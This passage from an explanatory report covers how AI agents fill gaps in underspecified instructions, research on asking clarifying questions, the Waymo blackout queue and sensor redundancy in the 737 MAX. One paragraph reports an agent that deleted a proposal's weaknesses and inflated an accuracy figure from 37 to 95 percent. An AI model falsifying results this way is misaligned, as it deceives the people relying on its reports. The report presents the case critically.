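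The figures come from unsupervised agents, so they do not predict accidents in a company where staff approve each command. Some of the models were also small or already dated by July 2026. Each task allows only one correct action, so the scoring may have penalized a few defensible choices. But none of these limitations easily explains why safe success fell from 67.9 to 8.6 percent within the same set of tasks.

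### How an agent fills a gap without saying so

The following invented example shows how such a mistake can happen.

1. A user asks an agent to delete the old branch. Three branches have been idle for months.
2. The delete command needs an exact name. The agent lists the branches and chooses the one with the oldest last change, because that is a common meaning of "old".
3. The command runs, and the chosen name becomes part of the text the model works from. Later steps treat it as if the user had supplied it.
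4. The agent reports that it has deleted the old branch.

The agent reports back in the user's own words, so the user has no sign that it made a choice. The same problem arises when software fills in a missing kidney result with the most common value and keeps no record that the result was missing. A language model produces likely continuations of the text before it, and a tool call with an empty field is rarely likely, so the model will usually supply a plausible value unless something prompts it to stop.

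*Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that operate a computer, reports two examples. In one, a user asked an agent running GPT-4.1 to share some notes with a person the user did not know well, but did not specify the level of access. The agent left the setting at its default, "Full Access". In the other, a user wanted to make sure a proposal was accepted, and an agent running GPT-5 deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy from 37 to 95 percent.

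The risk of error accumulates over a long task. If an agent has to fill five independent gaps and has an 80 percent chance of getting each one right, it gets all five right only 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of the time. Repeated runs of the same request may also produce different results. In AM-Bench, when the goal was missing, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 23.8 percent of tasks, but succeeded all three times on only 3.4 percent.

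In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) traced where agents get the material they fill in. They studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out, the team collected 176 cases in which a junior researcher had added information to a question after an unsatisfactory answer. The original questions often lacked a scope, such as a period or place (45 percent), a precise technical term (37 percent) or a preference about the answer (33 percent). The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions of each question to three agents.

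Removing the scope or the technical terms made the reports substantially worse at answering the original question, while removing preferences usually did little harm. The share of citations that supported their claims did not change significantly. A reader who checked the references would therefore find them sound, even if the report answered a different question from the one the user meant.

The researchers also checked whether each word in the agents' search queries came from the user's question, an earlier query or a document the agent had found. With incomplete questions, more words came from none of these, which suggests that the model supplied them from its training. Part of this increase is automatic, because if the researchers delete "NSAIDs" from a question and the agent correctly guesses it, the word no longer counts as coming from the user. The increase therefore doesn't show that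 the model filled the gaps wrongly.

All three agents most often showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Reports with stated assumptions lost more quality than the others in three of four comparisons. Stating assumptions may not have caused the loss, because the agents may have noticed only the largest gaps, which would have hurt the reports anyway.

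Not all agents guess silently, however. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user who could answer questions. Most GPT and Claude models, apart from the smaller ones, tended to state their assumptions. Qwen's and Google's models more often left them unstated, for example by planning a trip that required a car without saying so. When a parent asked how to limit a child's use of a tablet, Claude asked which device it was, while GPT gave instructions for several devices, which avoids guessing but makes the answer longer. A language model did the labelling, and it agreed with the majority of three human judges about 84 percent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

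Models can also guess when the task is just to answer a question. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested five models on questions after removing what each question referred to. The models asked for clarification or declined in 33.7 percent of cases and answered the rest. In the 469 cases where a model answered both the original and the altered question, 97 answers went from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

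### Which gaps models fill correctly

An agent that stopped at every gap would be useless, since every request leaves something out. *What Prompts Don't Say*, in which models guessed 41.1 percent of unstated requirements, shows that some are much easier to guess than others. Models guessed 65.2 percent of the requirements that developers had written into their existing prompts, such as putting a summary at the beginning, so developers were evidently spelling out many things the models would have done anyway. But models guessed only 22.9 percent of conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations. A general habit isn't enough to meet these, because the model also has to recognize when they apply.

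Agents can also look for missing information, as in GDPval. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, classes a removed detail as benign if agents can infer it from their surroundings, for instance by listing a folder's files. UnderSpecBench supports this distinction, since agents did better when the action was vague than when the target was. For example, an agent may learn from the files which branches exist, but not which one the user meant.

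Agents do not always look for what an instruction leaves out. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 scenarios in which the user omits a requirement that the agent could discover. For example, an agent asked to delete old documents to free up space should check which ones belong to active projects and which have backups. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of scenarios.

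That figure makes agents look worse than they would in everyday use. The researchers revised scenarios to make models fail and discarded those that all the frontier models they tried could pass. They also discarded scenarios that no model could pass, so each remaining requirement was at least discoverable. The low score shows that such oversights are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

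### Why training can favour guessing

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) studied a training method that rewards a model when its answer passes a software check. In the method's usual form, a correct answer scores 1 point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* points on average, so even a 1 percent chance of being right makes answering better than declining. Under Chow's rule, the model should never decline here, because a wrong answer scores no worse than declining.

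The researchers tested this on four small models that they trained on maths problems. The training reduced how often the models declined unanswerable questions, in some cases by more than 80 percent. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unsolvable versions, usually because a necessary fact was missing or vague, and gave the models 1 point for answering "I don't know" to those.

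This changes the best strategy. Suppose the model estimates that a problem has probability *q* of being unanswerable, and that it would solve the problem with probability *p* if it were answerable. Answering now earns (1 − *q*) × *p* on average, and declining earns *q*. If *p* is 0.5, declining is better when *q* is above one third.

After ordinary training, the three larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, declined no more than 2 percent of the unanswerable test problems. When training included the new problems, they declined 73 to 90 percent. They also declined many more unanswerable factual questions, although their training contained only maths. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly changed on the maths problems.

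Alongside the improvement, accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by a few points, and by as much as 10 points on one set of 40 competition problems. Flawed training data may have contributed, since about 13 percent of the supposedly unanswerable problems that the researchers checked were faulty. The experiment also made declining unusually easy, because every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if necessary, which users seldom include in their requests.

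This report includes no comparable experiment on large agents, but the incentive could be similar when developers reward an agent for passing tests. *TestJack* points out that such rewards give no credit for behaviour the tests do not check, so an agent may recognize an unstated requirement and still skip it. Many harnesses also include instructions to make as few changes as possible. If every training task is fully specified, asking the user a question adds a step and earns no reward, so the agent has no incentive to learn when to ask.

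## When a system should ask for missing information

An agent that never asks will sometimes guess wrong, but asking about everything leaves much of the work to the user. Under decision theory, an agent should ask rather than guess when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. This resembles Chow's rule for declining to predict, except that the agent finishes the task itself after getting the missing information.

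### What an answer is worth

Suppose a user tells an agent to send a report to Maria, and the address book contains two people with that name. Sending it to the right Maria is worth 10, sending it to the wrong one costs 20, and interrupting the user with a question costs 2. If the agent is 70 percent sure which Maria the user means, its choices are worth:

- guessing: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- asking: 10 − 2 = 8

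The agent should therefore ask. In general, if its best guess is right with probability *p*, guessing is worth 30*p* − 20. That is more than 8 only if *p* is above 28/30, or about 93 percent.

How sure the agent must be before it guesses depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the report is confidential and sending it to the wrong person carries a penalty of 200, the agent should guess only when it is more than 99 percent sure. If the user can recall the message and a mistake carries no penalty, 80 percent is enough.

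The calculation also assumes that the user knows the answer. Suppose the user can answer with probability *r*, and the agent otherwise has to guess at 70 percent confidence. Asking is then worth 10*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*) − 2, or 9*r* − 1. Guessing without asking is worth 1, so asking is better if *r* is above 2/9. Asking is therefore still better when the user can answer only a quarter of the time.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give the general formula for the value of a question *a* after a conversation *h*:

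*V*(*a* | *h*) = E_o[max_y E[*U*(*y*) | *h*, *a*, *o*]] − max_y E[*U*(*y*) | *h*]

Here *o* is the user's answer, *y* is the agent's action, and *U*(*y*) is how much the user values the result. The first term is the expected value of the best action after hearing the answer, and the second is the value of the best action without it. In the example these are 10 and 1, so the answer adds 9 and asking subtracts 2.

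A question has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer. When a user asks for a picture of a family at breakfast, the kind of wood in the table matters if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, but hardly matters if it is for a birthday card. Some questions have little value by themselves but lead to a useful one, so an agent that looks only one question ahead can undervalue them.

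The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates its chance of being right. If an agent is 95 percent confident but right only 70 percent of the time, it will guess and gain 1 on average when it could have gained 8 by asking.

### Recognizing a gap and acting on it

A model can recognize that a request is ambiguous and still answer it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because the answer differs for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when given only the questions, the models nearly always answered them. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for only about 5 percent of ambiguous questions.

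Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46 to 55 percent, but they then asked for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages make a question look answerable. But a passage about one film of *Annie*, for example, doesn't show which film the user meant.

The 60 to 80 percent figure overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. A model that called every question ambiguous would catch all the ambiguous ones. The models were also old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, and the researchers had told them to answer the questions.

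*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tested newer models on ambiguous programming tasks and found that nearly all still asked too few questions. Letting a model reason at length before replying did not help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked slightly fewer questions in this mode. This is probably because the model uses most of the extra reasoning to carry out an interpretation it has already chosen.

Telling agents that information may be missing seems to make them more likely to ask for it. *LHAW* gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user and warned them that the task might lack critical information. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 81 to 97 percent of attempts, depending on the benchmark. In AM-Bench, agents had no user to answer them and asked questions in 5 to 32 percent of runs with incomplete instructions. The models and tasks differed, so the warning may not explain the whole difference. Gemini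 3 Flash received the same warning but never asked a question on *LHAW*'s programming tasks.

### Choosing what to ask

Huang and colleagues, who devised the exact test for missing information, also asked models to choose the smallest set of missing values that would determine the answer to a logic problem. No model chose correctly more than 40 percent of the time when two values were missing, or more than 20 percent when three were missing. Telling the models how many values to choose helped only a little. They solved the problems when the researchers supplied the missing values, so their difficulty was in working out what to ask for.

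Choosing all the questions in advance is harder than asking one at a time, because a conversation lets the model correct itself. In the same problems, when a model's first question wasn't useful but its second was, it ended up with enough information almost as often as when the first was useful. The difference was within 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models. Spreading a fixed number of questions over several turns also often worked better than asking them together.

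As more information was missing, the correlation between how many turns a model took and how often it got enough information rose from 0.19 to 0.66. This compares different models, so it does not prove that making a weak model ask more would help. In the mathematics problems, limiting models to one question per turn often made them stop early and guess.

The order of questions can matter too. For a patient with pelvic pain, whether the pain is acute or chronic determines which examination comes next. In tasks based on diagnostic guidelines like this one, models that asked in the wrong order gave less accurate final answers, even when they collected every fact they needed. Huang and colleagues treated all questions as equally expensive, but a doctor would usually ask how long the pain has lasted before ordering a scan, partly because asking is much cheaper.

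### Asking too much or too little

*LHAW* measures how much asking for missing information helps in long tasks. It takes tasks from three existing benchmarks and removes one or two details from each, producing 285 incomplete versions. It runs each version three times without a user to ask and three times with one. The table covers MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to computer programs. A task counts as solved if at least one of the three attempts succeeds.

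| Benchmark and model | Attempts with a question | Solved without asking | Solved when able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| MCP-Atlas, Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

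On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 14 questions for each additional task it solved, while Sonnet asked about 6. If turning a failure into a success is worth 30 and each question subtracts 2, as in the example of the two Marias, the questions would subtract about 28 per additional success for GPT-5.2 and about 12 for Sonnet. Both would still come out ahead, but GPT-5.2 only barely.

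On SWE-Bench Pro, asking often worked better. GPT-5.2, which often asked, started 10 points behind Sonnet, which seldom did, and finished 12 points ahead. In the versions where the missing detail was essential, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 0 to 71 percent, while Sonnet's rose from 45 to 48 percent.

*LHAW* also sorts the mistakes agents make when asking questions into seven types. A language model classified the mistakes, and one attempt could contain several. The figures are percentages of the attempts in which the agent asked something.

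| Mistake | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly formed question | 97 | 77 | 45 |
| Question about the wrong thing | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| Too many questions | 38 | 22 | 8 |
| Too few questions | 21 | 25 | 31 |
| Answer misunderstood | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| Answer not used properly | 15 | 10 | 12 |
| Bad timing or order | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The most common mistake was combining several questions in one. This may do little harm, since GPT-5.2 made mistakes in the form of its questions in nearly every attempt and still gained at least as much from asking as any other model on these two benchmarks. Asking too little looks more serious, since across all the models it occurred in 26 percent of attempts with questions but in 48 percent of the failed ones.

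Agents can adjust how much they ask. When the instructions said that the user was sitting with the agent and waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions in 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas. When the instructions described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a failure, it asked 124. Asking 124 questions raised the average share of each task completed by 16.7 points, and asking 266 raised it by 25.6, so each additional question added about half as much on average. Whether the additional questions were worth asking depends on the value of the user's time, which is scarcer if one person has to answer many agents.

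Sonnet's instructions specified when to interrupt, so its restraint does not show that it weighed the benefits of interrupting against the drawbacks. The experiments also used a simulated user who knew exactly which details were missing.

### Training models to ask

Developers can train a small model only to ask questions and leave the task itself to another model. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this for programming in *Asking What Matters*. When they removed information from bug reports, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. Error messages and similar evidence of what had gone wrong best predicted success, although the uncertainty ranges for different kinds of information overlapped.

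Users must also be able to answer the questions. Most people who report a fault can copy an error message, but few know the internal state of the program's cache manager. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Clariti, by rewarding questions that asked for something not already in the report, were specific to the fault, could be answered by the user, and concerned the kinds of information that had predicted success. They then tested it on 250 incomplete reports, using the same agent for every repair.

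| Source of questions | Faults repaired | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti matched GPT-5 while asking 41 percent fewer questions. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to only three reports, which is too few to show that its questions led to more repairs.

The complete report contained the answer to only about 37 percent of the questions from either model. Real users may know more or less than they wrote down. In the example of the two Marias, a 37 percent chance of an answer is still enough to make asking worthwhile.

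Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4 percent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's context. Their own data make this doubtful, and something else probably contributed to the fall. In that version, 34 percent of the questions were answerable, only 3 points fewer than in the full version. GPT-5 nano's questions were answerable equally often, yet the agent using them repaired 29.6 percent of the faults.

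Pranav M R and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model to ask users about the pictures they want. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid up to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as a short request. The model questioned a simulated user who had the full description, then wrote its own description for an image generator. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

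When each model could ask one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7 percent of the details and the trained model recovered 78.2 percent. When they couldn't ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8 percent and the trained model 13.6 percent, so training had improved the model's questions but not its ability to guess the details.

The team then tested both models with 76 people, who tried to reproduce a photograph and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. They answered an average of 2.81 questions per picture with the trained model and 4.90 with the untrained one, and finished in 440 seconds rather than 534. The questions made the images only slightly more similar to the photographs, adding 0.016 with the trained model and 0.0085 with the untrained one on a scale with a maximum of 1.

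Training reduced interruptions and the time taken, but it lengthened the average conversation from 195 words to 267. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, and people's answers were about 17 words longer.

Training did not teach the model when to stop asking questions. When it could decide this in the simulations, it usually asked too few, and average recovery fell by 7 to 13 points. This is probably because the model never chose when to stop during training and was never penalized for asking a question. It could therefore learn which questions were valuable without learning to weigh their value against a penalty.

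### When every guess contains the same mistake

To decide whether to ask, an agent needs some measure of its own uncertainty. A common method in programming is to have a model write several programs from the same description and see whether they behave alike. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested a version of this method with a simulated user:

1. The model writes up to ten programs from the description.
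2. Software runs them on the same inputs and groups those that give the same results.
3. If there is more than one group, the model asks the user a question based on the difference, adds the answer to the description and starts again.
4. If all the programs agree, the model returns one of them.

Asking for missing information raised GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on deliberately ambiguous versions of short Python problems from 36.4 percent to 46.8 percent after one round, and to 51.3 percent after about four. The model solved 75.8 percent of the problems when given the original descriptions.

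Much of the remaining gap comes from mistakes that all the programs share. In one problem, the task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of either kind, but the correct answer under the problem's tests was the largest whole number. Because the programs agreed, the method would have treated the description as clear and asked no question. In GPT-4.1-mini's simulated conversations, 23 percent of the ambiguous problems ended with a wrong program and no question. The share ranged from 11 to 49.7 percent across the five sets of incomplete problems.

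Shared mistakes can also lead the model to ask the wrong questions. If two programs both wrongly return decimals but treat an empty list differently, the model will ask about empty lists. The user's answer makes the programs agree, and the model returns one that still has the decimal error.

Writing more programs helps only if the model sometimes finds the right interpretation. If it does so in 1 percent of attempts, ten programs will all miss it about 90 percent of the time, and 300 programs will all miss it about 5 percent of the time. Richter and Papadakis estimate that writing 300 programs for each of 378 problems with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost more than $391, compared with about $13 for ten per problem.

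Tests of newer models show small gains from asking questions. *CONTRA* (2026) presents a method for finding questions whose answers would change what the program does. The method raised GPT-5.5's success on incomplete programming tasks from 62.5 to 64.6 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 56.1 to 57.3 percent. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method that compares programs as described above, reduced Gemini's success to 53.4 percent, so asking can make the result worse.

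Models also overlook missing information when people ask for data in ordinary language. For example, a request for last month's sales leaves open whether to count cancelled orders. *Asking but Missing* (2026) found that answering a model's questions improved accuracy for all twelve models tested. In the four models whose errors it examined further, the largest share of the remaining failures came from decisions the models never asked about.

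### Required parameters in tool calls

A tool's schema marks some parameters, such as a date or an account number, as required. Suppose a calendar tool requires a person, a date and a time, and a user asks an agent to set up a meeting with Priya tomorrow. If the agent leaves the time empty, the interface rejects the call, and the error message gives the agent a reason to ask. If the agent enters 10:00, the call is valid, and the interface has no way to distinguish a time the user chose from one the model made up, just as the data pipeline at Google could not distinguish an error code of −1 from a real integer.

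Marking a parameter as required can even lead the model to invent a value. Some interfaces force the model's output to fit the schema, so once the model starts a call, it cannot leave a required field blank. Developers can reduce the problem by allowing the value "unknown" or by giving the model a separate tool for asking questions.

Engineers can also require the model to record where each value came from. If the model records that the user supplied the time, it can be required to quote the user's words, and software can check whether those words appear in the conversation. This would catch an invented quotation but not a misreading of a real one. For actions that are hard to undo, the interface can show the user the filled-in call before running it. This interrupts the user before each such action, but a wrong time is usually easy to spot.

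In some versions of the MCP-Atlas tasks in *LHAW*, the missing detail was an input in the benchmark's narrower sense, such as a data source, a file location or an order number. Tool calls often need these values. The table gives the percentage of these versions that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Complete instructions | Input missing | Input missing, able to ask |
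|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 49.0 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 40.8 | 83.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 34.7 | 75.5 |

Asking recovered most of the lost performance. The scores of 100 result from how the developers selected tasks, since they kept only those that all three models had solved at least once. A model that solved a task by luck might have failed it in a second round even with complete instructions, so the missing inputs may account for slightly less than the full drop. Some versions also lacked a second detail of a different kind.

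The 35 to 49 percent of tasks that agents solved without asking include some where they could find the missing value themselves. Looking up a value requires nothing from the user, so under the value-of-information rule an agent should usually try that before asking.

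## Lost sensor readings and signals in vehicles and aircraft

The rule for asking questions gave each question a fixed burden, which was 2 points in the example of the two Marias. That is reasonable when one agent asks one user. In a fleet of driverless cars, a small group of remote workers answers every car's questions, and a single event can prompt hundreds of cars to ask at once. Each car then waits longer for its answer, and a car that waits in the road obstructs traffic.

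### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there (Fortune, 2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of driverless taxis run by Waymo were working in the area.

Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals by having its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and then take turns crossing. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it should proceed, a precaution the company adopted early in its deployment. The car waits for the worker's reply, and the worker does not take over the driving. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the worker advises the car on the safest action, and the car typically then proceeds.

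The company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) gave this sequence of events:

1. Some signals were dark by noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
2. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling some cars because its own buildings had lost power.
3. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual volume and answers slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at dark intersections, adding to the congestion.
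4. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people retrieved it. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Its summary also mentions "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalling, but that is the number of stops, and many cars stopped more than once.

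Waymo pointed out that the 1,593 stops include some caused by heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour, and that it is not always clear whether a car needed the help it received. The count therefore does not measure how often the cars failed to handle the missing signals. It also leaves out how long each stop lasted beyond two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

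SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transit vehicle by 41. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFMTA thinks the incidents were undercounted because its staff were busy with the emergency.

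These records also complicate Waymo's account. The first fire crew reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, and found a Waymo blocking traffic. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension stopped new trips, but Waymo let passengers finish their journeys, and cars already on the road still had to get through the dark intersections.

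### How the queue grew

Waymo has not published how many requests its cars sent, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the remote workers can clear 80 requests a minute. As long as fewer than 80 arrive each minute, most cars get an answer quickly. If an outage raises arrivals to 120 a minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 400/80 = 5 minutes. After half an hour, the wait is 15 minutes.

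The backlog also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall to 60 a minute after the first ten minutes, the queue shrinks by only 20 a minute and takes another 20 minutes to clear.

Waymo wrote that its confirmation checks had worked well in smaller outages. In the example, an outage that raised arrivals from 30 to 70 a minute would hardly have affected waiting times, so it would have given little warning of what happens at 120, and a test of one car at one dark signal would have given none.

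The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all 70 had been on duty and helping only the 829 cars in the affected area, each would have covered about 12 cars. The real number could be quite different, because Waymo also operates in other cities, its assistants presumably work in shifts, and it declined to disclose its ratio of remote workers to cars.

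### What Waymo and California changed

Hiring more assistants would shorten the queue, but Waymo can now also reduce the number of requests by telling its cars which regions have a blackout. Its system also alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can respond earlier.

Another invented example shows why the regional marker helps. Suppose a car detects no light on a signal, either because the signal has no power or because glare hides a working light. The car should ask for confirmation whenever the chance that the signal is working is above 1 percent. On an ordinary day, 10 percent of such signals are working, so the car asks. In a region with a known blackout, only 0.5 percent are working, so the marker lets every car there treat the signal as a four-way stop without asking.

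But the marker is also an input, and it can become out of date. If power returns to part of the region before anyone removes the marker, more of the signals that look dark to the cars will actually be working, and the cars will be too confident that they are out. Waymo's filing does not include test results for the new system or explain how the system handles a partial return of power.

California's regulators focused on what happens once a car is in the way. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules set standards for remote workers and require companies to report immobilized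 vehicles. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

A faster answer on the hotline would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on one call, but it would not by itself have moved the car. An order to leave an area also works only if the car can drive away, and a car waiting for confirmation at a dark signal may not be able to.

A later state law, Senate Bill 1246, deals with this more directly. It will penalize companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes in an emergency, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Companies must also provide local technicians who can help move cars, and must tell the authorities where their vehicles are during a system-wide failure. The law takes effect in July 2028.

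The Public Utilities Commission had asked Waymo for the figures on stopped cars. The commission's first proposed decision in the same proceeding, CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers permits and airports but does not set rules for power outages. It also covers public disclosure of each service's operational design domain, the conditions in which its cars are meant to work. SFMTA had asked the commission to make disaster planning an early priority and to require companies to test their emergency plans with local agencies.

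### Backups that fail together

Engineers often protect against a lost input by having a second source for it, which they call redundancy. If one sensor fails once in 1,000 uses, and a second fails equally often for unrelated reasons, both fail together in

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

of uses. The calculation depends on the word "unrelated". Suppose instead that 10 percent of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a power cut, ice, or an error in software that both use. The shared cause then occurs in

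1/1,000 × 10% = 1/10,000

of uses. Separate failures that happen to coincide add less than one in a million. The pair is therefore about 100 times less reliable than the first calculation suggests.

Adding a third sensor of the same kind hardly helps. Independent faults would disable all three only once in a billion uses, but the shared cause would still disable them once in 10,000. Reducing the proportion of failures with a shared cause from 10 percent to 1 percent would help much more, because all the sensors would then fail together only about once in 100,000 uses. Engineers can do this by giving the sensors separate power supplies or by using sensors that work in different ways. A camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, have different weaknesses, although thick fog affects both.

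The remote workers were a backup for Waymo's cars, but the blackout caused many cars to need help at once. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1 percent chance of needing help in any minute, for unrelated reasons. The workers then get 8 requests a minute on average, and more than 20 in fewer than one minute in 10,000. A company could reasonably employ enough people to handle 20. But if a blackout raises every car's chance to 15 percent, the average rises to 120 requests a minute. The cars also run the same software, so they are likely to be unsure about the same things.

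The number of sensors an aircraft or car needs also depends on what the system does when they disagree. With two readings, the system can detect a fault but cannot tell which reading is wrong. With three, it can use the middle one. If three sensors read 4, 5 and 25 degrees, the middle value is 5, while the average, 11.3, is not close to any of the readings.

When two of three sensors fail in the same way, a system that follows the majority can reject the one that works. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people aboard. French investigators found that water had entered two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors when workers rinsed the fuselage without covering the sensors. The water froze in flight and the two sensors stuck at nearly the same angle, so their matching readings appeared correct. The crew then flew very slowly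 to check the aircraft's stall protection, which the stuck sensors had disabled. The investigators also blamed the decision to carry out that check at low altitude.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when the angle was high, the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand. MCAS was conventional automation that followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data.

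The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. Indonesia's accident investigators found that on Lion Air Flight 610, in October 2018, the sensor in use had a calibration error and read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down. The pilots raised it more than 20 times, but MCAS could activate again after each correction. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

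In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after takeoff, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's preliminary report states that the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one never went above 15.3. Comparing the two would have shown that at least one was wrong, but the plane's MCAS flight-control software did not compare them.

Like the −1 in Google's data pipeline, the false reading was a number mistaken for a valid measurement. A missing reading might have been safer, because the software would have had nothing to act on.

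Boeing was relying on the pilots as a backup. A US House of Representatives committee found in a September 2020 report that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognize and counter a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the crews lacked information they needed to serve as a backup. They also had to diagnose the problem while several other warnings were sounding.

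The revised software compares the readings from both sensors. If they differ by 5.5 degrees or more with the flaps up, MCAS does not operate. It can activate only once each time the angle becomes too high, and it can no longer push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. In the Ethiopian case, the readings differed by about 59 degrees, which would have switched MCAS off.

Two sensors are enough for this purpose because pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. The software only needs to stop when the sensors disagree, without determining which one is right. A driverless car that detects unreliable sensor readings on a busy road cannot simply switch off its driving software, so its designers must decide what it should do instead.

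### Stopping safely

A fallback is the action a system takes when it cannot operate normally. A driverless car's usual fallback is to reach what the engineering body SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip should not continue. The car might stop where it is, pull over, or drive slowly to a car park.

The car needs information to choose among these fallbacks. To pull over, it has to determine where the edge of the road is, whether the space is free, and whether it is safe to move at all. The fault that triggered the fallback may have removed some of that information.

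A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, shows how badly this can go. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate it, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Their report of January 2024 reconstructs the events:

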